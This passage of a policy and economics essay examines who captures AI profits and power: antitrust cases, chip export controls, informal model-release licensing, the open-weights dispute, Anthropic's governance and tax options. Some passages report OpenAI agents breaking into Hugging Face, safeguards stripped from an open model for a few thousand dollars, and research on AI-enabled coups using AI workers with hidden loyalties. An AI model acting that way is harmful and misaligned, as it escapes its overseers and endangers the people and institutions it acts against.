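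Sharing data would be harder for AI than for search. Even for search data, Mehta required a technical committee and several layers of privacy protection (Hoodline, 2026). Records of AI use can contain a company's source code or contracts, and many customers have forbidden developers to even train on them.

Google and the government have both appealed in the search monopoly case. Google argues that it won through "competition on the merits" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The government wants the payment ban but has stopped asking for the sale of Chrome. They jointly asked to argue the case as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also disputing in the lower court how to carry out the remedies.

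Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes that American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up big technology companies. In the latest case, a judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but let the company keep it. Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial. An AI company that loses an antitrust case is therefore more likely to have to share assets than to sell them.

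### Inquiries into AI companies

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and all three cloud companies also built their own models. The staff worried that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing capacity and engineers (MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025)). Another concern was "circular spending", in which a developer spends an investor's money on that investor's services (Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships*). A rival cloud company can't easily win this business by charging less.

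Ferguson (2025) disagreed with part of the FTC's report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, three days before he became the agency's chair. The report gave warnings but did not order anyone to change a contract. The sums have since grown, and Anthropic alone now owes Google's cloud business six times the $20 billion that the FTC counted.

Regulators have acted more on bundling and access to customers. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the FTC was asking competitors how Microsoft bundles AI with Windows and Office. That month the European Commission told Meta that shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp appeared to break competition law, and that it planned to make Meta readmit them while the case continued. In January the Commission had begun to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data with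 them. The same month, Britain's competition authority proposed letting publishers keep their work out of Google's AI summaries without disappearing from its search results. These cases concern control of customers or data, and none would make a developer share its weights.

China's antitrust regulator said in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions of an earlier takeover. Antitrust can do little about a true shortage, because ordering TSMC to charge less would only shift the scarcity rent to its customers.

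*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) anticipates that AI developers could give worse service to customers they compete with, a problem no regulator has tackled yet. Cursor, for example, buys models from Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with it. Without raising any price, Anthropic could answer Cursor's requests more slowly or give it new features later. The paper proposes that developers treat outside customers as well as their own products, but only where customers would find it costly to switch and the developer both competes with them and is able to treat them worse. Auditors would compare the slowest requests and flag a gap of more than about 15 percent that lasted a week without a good reason. Anthropic would have to explain the difference if, for a week, 5 percent of Claude Code's requests took longer than 10 seconds and 5 percent of Cursor's took longer than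 12.

This seems workable because it requires neither the weights nor customers' data. But a developer can have legitimate reasons for a gap, such as running its own product in the same building as the model. American courts are also reluctant to tell companies whom they must deal with, so the idea has better prospects in Europe, where large platforms already have similar duties.

### Who gains from chip export controls

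The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The aim is security, but the controls also change who profits from scarce chips.

Suppose owners have 100 megawatts of computing capacity to rent. At $30 million per megawatt a year, Chinese customers would rent 20 megawatts and customers elsewhere would rent the other 80. Customers elsewhere would rent all 100 only if the price fell to $20 million, so a ban on renting to China would lower the price to that level. The owners would lose $1 billion a year, and customers elsewhere would save $800 million a year on the 80 megawatts they would have rented anyway. If customers elsewhere were willing to rent all 100 megawatts at $30 million, the ban would cost the owners nothing.

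The market looked like the second case for most of 2026. By November, new export rules had left some capacity without tenants, and the market had begun to look like the first case. American developers gain from cheaper compute and from weaker Chinese rivals. The controls make chips scarcer inside China, so anyone who has them, including Huawei, can charge more.

A government can also take part of the rent. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the proceeds.

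### Permission to release a model

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told the security agencies to build a secret test of how well models can attack computer systems. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify, and may give the government access up to 30 days before release. Nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to a clause quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

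Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreigner, even one inside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). It restored them on July 1. A Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether export law covers a model that people use over the internet without receiving a copy. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

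*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who could see it. The group Protect Democracy has sued for information, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

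A review's effect on profits depends on which companies it delays. In the earlier example of a $3 billion model that sells for a year, each month of lead over an open-weight substitute was worth $250 million. A 30-day review would cost the developer roughly that much if the substitute still arrived on the same date. The cost would be smaller if the follower had to wait for the model's release before distilling it. If a review delays only one developer, its competitors gain. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI and Google had one fewer rival at the frontier.

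Secrecy adds to this advantage for large companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can call the officials who decide, while a newcomer with a strong model may not know that it needs permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic over an earlier dispute about military use of Claude. If so, the threat of losing its permission could outweigh any protection the system gives Anthropic from rivals.

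### Rules for Chinese open-weight models

On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compare the models to the Huawei telephone equipment that Congress set aside $5 billion to remove (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen fear that Beijing is making foreign companies dependent on cheap models that they will later have to pay for, and they cite new licenses that require some large users to negotiate separate terms. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models to replace them. The government had already banned DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies' computer systems in October (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

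The example of a task that uses 2 million tokens shows what a wider ban could do to prices. DeepSeek's Flash model does the task for $1.20 and succeeds 70 percent of the time, a closed model succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a failure costs the customer $50. The most the customer would pay for the closed model is

1.20 + (0.9 − 0.7) × 50 = 11.20 dollars.

Suppose a ban leaves only an American open-weight model that costs $4 and succeeds half the time. The limit rises to

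4 + (0.9 − 0.5) × 50 = 24 dollars,

so closed developers could charge more than twice as much, unless they undercut one another. The customer would also be worse off without paying more, because the fallback is worse. Good American open models would reverse much of this effect, so the chairmen's two recommendations work better together. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote such models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

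A broad ban might not survive in court. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

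China could also reduce the supply of free models. In October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or API. It exempts technology that developers have already published and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Chinese developers could therefore keep releasing most of their free models abroad. But if Beijing refused licenses for the best new ones, American developers of closed models would no longer face their cheapest competition, even without any action by Congress.

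### The July dispute over open weights

In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban Chinese models led to the open letter that Microsoft organized. In a passage Willison quotes, the signers argued that closed models can be misused or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". With open weights, many more people can look for flaws and build safeguards.

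Critics accused closed developers of seeking protection from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that heavier scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules written for the public serve the companies they regulate. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports his view and notes that closed developers stand to benefit from such scrutiny.

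Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He also thought a ban wouldn't address the danger, because criminals and foreign armies would ignore a rule for American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and perhaps never release them. His second is that people will use models for cyber or biological attacks. Once weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them or watch how people use them. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

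The events of 2026 support both sides. In July, OpenAI agents running on closed models broke into the open-model platform Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that the defenders were using commercial models whose restrictions blocked some of the work they needed to do. On the other side, the House chairmen report that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, the Zhipu model that caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview at hacking. They also describe break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions by an attacker whose tool ran on a DeepSeek model.

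The charge of self-interest doesn't settle the matter, since all three of Amodei's measures could raise Anthropic's profits and many of the letter's signers earn more when models are cheap. Amodei's proposals are also much narrower than a ban, which a company seeking only protection would have wanted. His weakest point is his complaint about distillation, which Mishcon de Reya finds hard to reconcile with the industry's own use of pirated books.

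### Designing safety rules that protect incumbents less

A safety rule raises rents when it costs small companies proportionally more than large ones. If testing a model costs $20 million, the expense would be negligible for Anthropic but would take 40 percent of revenue at a company with $50 million in revenue. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure as long as AI companies don't set the threshold alone. The government could also run the tests at its own expense, or charge developers a fee in proportion to their revenue.

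An exemption for weaker models would not entirely remove the conflict. The open-weight models that do most to hold down Anthropic's prices for difficult work are the most capable ones, which are also the most likely to cross the threshold. Even under a fair test, a regulator might reasonably allow a risky closed model and forbid an equally risky open-weight one, because a developer can limit a closed model to a few vetted customers and cut them off if something goes wrong, but can't do that with published weights. The rule would then serve a real safety purpose while also giving closed developers a real advantage.

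Rules can at least keep that advantage close to what safety requires. If a regulator publishes the threshold, newcomers know when they need permission, and if it must decide within a fixed time, rivals can't profit from an endless review. The threshold should also rise once an ability is widespread, because banning new models that can do no more than ones anyone can already download mainly protects existing sellers. The James Madison Institute would avoid compulsory approval and rely on CAISI's voluntary tests, because officials who can block a model could use that power to demand political favors. Voluntary tests would create less rent, but they would do little about a developer that refused to take part.

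## What each outcome would mean for the concentration of power

Income from AI and control over AI can belong to different parties. Income pays for lobbying, acquisitions and new data centers, while control means deciding who may use a model and for what. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, though the department owned no Anthropic shares and earned nothing from the models.

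| Who collects the rents | Who gains bargaining power | Governments that can most easily tax or regulate the income | What could dislodge the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few model developers | Developers, over their customers and over countries that import AI | Mainly the United States | An equally good open-weight model, or a leak of the weights |
| Owners of chips and data centers | Chip and memory makers and the large clouds | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and any country that hosts data centers | New factories, or models that need fewer chips |
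| Firms with data and customers | Software companies, banks, hospitals and other established firms | Each country where the firms operate | Rules that let customers move their records, or rivals that reorganize faster |
| Users | Customers, over all their suppliers | Each country, through taxes on sales and wages | Mergers, bankruptcies among developers, or a ban on open weights |

A large market share doesn't always bring this kind of power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that efficient companies can win a large share without weakening competition. Rents from data and customers wouldn't necessarily stay with today's biggest firms either. In a model by Firooz (2026), industries that use AI become less concentrated once its use is widespread, because smaller firms start using it and take business from the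 leaders.

### Income and votes at Anthropic

Investors in Anthropic's stock market offering got a claim on future profits but very little control over the company. They bought 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, according to Anthropic (2026). At $83 each, the shares cost about $93.5 billion.

| Holder | Claim on profits | Say over the company |
|---|---|---|
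| Public shareholders and others with Class A shares | Yes | 49.9% of most votes, shared among them |
| The founders' company, with one Class F share | None from this share | 50.1% of most votes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one Class T share | None | Elects most of the directors |
| Amazon, Google and other partners, with Class N shares | Yes | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| Employees, with Class E shares | None from these shares | Votes on a few matters |

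Anthropic warned investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If all seven do so, together they will own about 2 percent of the company and still control 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters.

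The founders' power has limits. If most of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's right to elect most directors has no end date, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The blogger loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), written in October before the offering, that the trust's own agreement was not public, so outsiders couldn't see how shareholders might dissolve it.

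Under this structure, outside investors can't replace the directors. That makes it easier for Anthropic to turn down profitable but dangerous business, but it also means investors can do little if the founders use their power badly. As Anthropic's suppliers and resellers, Amazon and Google have influence that the table doesn't show.

### Power without large profits

A developer can favor some customers over others without earning a high profit margin. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a fiercely competitive market for models, with prices that many observers thought barely covered running costs. Yet OpenAI had let a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, use GPT-4 before anyone else, which gave them a head start over their competitors.

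Korinek and Vipra worry that the competition won't last, because training costs may grow faster than the market. Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year before training costs, and each must spend $10 billion on training, so six can break even. If training costs triple the next year while combined earnings double, only four can break even, and after another year of the same growth, only two. A better model could also help its developer build the next one faster, widening the developer's lead. If AI could eventually do any mental work, the market for models would be the whole economy, and Korinek and Vipra expect that concentration would then give the leading companies unprecedented social and political power.

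They don't claim to know this will happen. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market that OpenAI dominated, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about force than about market share. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, they argue that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy, once AI surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Today even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, but AI workers could be loyal to one leader or have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. *AI-enabled coups* considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely to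 attempt such a coup.

None of these dangers depends on who earns the profits. A developer that sold its ordinary models at cost could still keep a much better one for itself. Owners of data centers could act as a check, since running a large AI workforce takes a great deal of computing capacity. But that check disappears if the same company owns both the model and the data centers, or if the government controls access to both.

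### Countries that import AI

Most countries have no frontier developer, so high prices for AI would send much of the gain abroad. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier charges each firm an access fee, like a subscription, and a usage fee, like a price per token. Firms that adopt AI stop hiring one group of workers. Those workers have to find jobs in the rest of the economy, which pushes down wages there.

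The change in the country's real income is

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀).

Here m is the cost of producing one more unit in the industry that adopts AI, α is the share of spending that goes to that industry, φ is the access fee, and F is each firm's other fixed costs. Y is national income, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. Subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after AI. The first term is the gain from cheaper production. The second is the loss when access fees leave room for fewer firms and products. The third falls if wages drop or money goes abroad.

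Suppose α is 0.5 and σ is 3. If AI is cheap, has no access fee and halves production costs, the country gains 41 percent as long as its income stays the same. If high usage fees reduce the saving to 20 percent and the access fee adds a quarter to firms' fixed costs, the gain before any change in income is only about 6 percent. The country is then worse off if its income falls by more than about 5 percent.

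In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a small rise in the price of AI makes goods more expensive but doesn't bring back the jobs AI replaced. Raising the price of a machine usually helps the workers it replaces, because some employers go back to hiring people. Without that rehiring, displaced workers may lose once when cheap AI arrives and again when its price goes up, which Athey and Scott Morton call a "double harm."

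A government that limited only the price per token might achieve little, because the supplier could raise its access fee instead. Athey and Scott Morton therefore suggest regulating both fees, as well as helping displaced workers become productive elsewhere. They also warn that concentrated ownership could make AI harder to tax, even when the owners are domestic companies, because it would give them more political power.

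The single supplier in the study is much more powerful than any developer was in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices and anyone could download good models. The results show what an importing country could lose if that competition ends.

### States that no longer depend on workers

Even very cheap AI is of limited use to people who have lost their income. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that these people could also lose political influence. It compares the danger to the resource curse, in which a government that lives on oil money neglects its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Since the industrial revolution, strong states have needed skilled workers and prosperous customers, which gave them a reason to provide good schools and a fair amount of freedom. If AI did most of the work, states and companies would lose that reason. Drago expects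 the outcome to become permanent within one to five years after AI that outperforms people at most economic activity becomes widely available.

Taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and corporate income tax brings in about a tenth. If wages collapsed, the government would have to raise far more from the owners of AI. A government that got half its revenue from one developer would find it hard to refuse that developer's demands. If the same income were spread among thousands of banks, hospitals and manufacturers, no single firm could make such demands. But those firms might not need many workers either, so spreading the income would solve only part of the problem.

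Norway shows that a government with a large income from oil can stay democratic. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and it saves much of the money in a public fund. But its government still depends on its people to do most of the country's work. Drago and Laine describe a state that wouldn't depend on its people in this way, and no country has been in that position.

### Whether open weights spread power

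The usual reply to these warnings is that competition will prevent anyone from gaining so much power. If several companies sell equally good models, none of them has exclusive access to dangerous abilities. Once weights are public, a developer can't cut off a customer it dislikes, and a foreign government can't easily do so either.

This protection would come late, because open-weight models are still months behind the best closed ones, and a group might need only those months to carry out a coup.

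Open weights can create a different danger. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, predicts that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos will reach competitors and eventually open-weight models. Attacking important computer systems would then take fewer people, and a small group could do great political damage by choosing the right moment, without overpowering anyone. Korinek and Vipra expect that releasing models publicly would become unacceptable if the models posed severe risks, and they add that competition can tempt developers to neglect safety.

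A free model also doesn't give everyone the same power. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for Kimi K3. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts including cooling, a company with five gigawatts could run about 39,000 groups of 64. Someone with one group could write software or attack a company's network, but couldn't match the AI workforce of a company with 39,000.

Publishing weights does more to protect customers from a developer that controls access than to protect a country from a group with enormous computing capacity.

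### Taxes, public stakes and promises

A tax on profits works no matter who collects the rents, provided that companies can first deduct what they invest. But developers can move profits abroad by licensing their weights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. They can also spend the money on research, which leaves little to tax, as Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss shows. Countries that only buy AI collect almost nothing from such a tax. Several European countries instead tax big digital companies on local revenue, and the United States has threatened tariffs in response.

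Data centers are harder to move than profits, so some people propose taxing computing capacity. Who pays the tax depends on whether capacity is scarce. Suppose a megawatt costs its owner $10 million a year and a shortage lets the owner charge $30 million. A tax of $5 million a year comes out of the owner's rent, because customers are already paying as much as the owner can get. Once enough new data centers bring the price down to $10 million, the same tax raises the price to $15 million and customers pay the whole tax. The main weakness of a compute tax is that it captures rents only during a shortage. It also encourages companies to build their next data centers elsewhere.

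Public stakes would give citizens a share of the profits, perhaps through a wealth fund like Norway's. But a government that buys shares at the market price pays for the expected rents in advance, so it can expect only a normal return. To collect part of the rents, it has to get the shares for less. In August 2025 the American government took about 10 percent of Intel at a discount, in exchange for grants that it had mostly promised already. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake brought income but little control. The main weakness of public stakes is that a state that owns part of an AI company has a reason to protect it from competitors.

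Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $82 billion at the end of the first day of trading. Like the Anthropic shares that Amazon and Google hold, they have no voting rights.

Companies that sign the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020, promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous compared with the world economy. Signing before anyone knows who will win costs little, because every company thinks a windfall is unlikely. The main weakness is that a company may never owe anything, even if AI makes its industry very rich. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output, a company would need a profit of roughly $1.2 trillion a year. Nvidia was earning about $144 billion a year in late 2025, and Anthropic was far behind. Rents divided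 among several chipmakers, clouds and developers could be huge in total without any one company reaching the threshold, and if one did, somebody would still have to enforce the promise.

### Portability and a shared model

Portability rules let customers take their records to a new supplier, so these rules matter most if the rents go to companies whose customers can't leave. The European Union's Data Act will ban fees for switching cloud providers from January 2027. Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for APIs, which would make it easier to change models. The main weakness of portability rules is that exporting files doesn't make a new agent work as well as the old one, especially if the old one learned how an office operates but never recorded it. Regulation can also be slow. Korinek and Vipra note that a company must meet the criteria of the EU's Digital Markets Act for three years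 before the strictest duties apply, which is longer than most AI models have stayed in use.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo want middle powers to share an open-weight model, which would be insurance against a foreign government or developer restricting access to the best models, or one supplier locking in the whole market. They think middle powers could afford a model just behind the frontier because China's open-weight models are close to the frontier, even though private investors put only $12.4 billion into AI there in 2025, compared with $286 billion in the United States. These figures leave out state money, so they probably understate what China spent.

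A reader of their essay objected that if models are becoming interchangeable, Europe should let American companies compete and should support the businesses that use their models. That works as long as the companies keep competing and Europeans can still buy the models. When Anthropic had to switch off its best models in June, a model that Europe could run itself would have given European customers an alternative.

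Another reader, who had helped write an earlier proposal for a European AI laboratory, replied that open models were falling further behind and that Europe should build more computing capacity. The tests from 2026 don't show a clear trend in the gap, but the point about capacity is a good one, because a shared model is much less useful as insurance if foreign companies own the only chips that can run it.

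The plan's main weakness is that countries have little reason to pay for it. If ten countries split $5 billion a year, each pays $500 million, while an eleventh can download the same weights for free. The members would also have to decide what to do if the model became dangerous. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want its weights to stay open by default, whereas a rival plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, would close the model as it became more capable.
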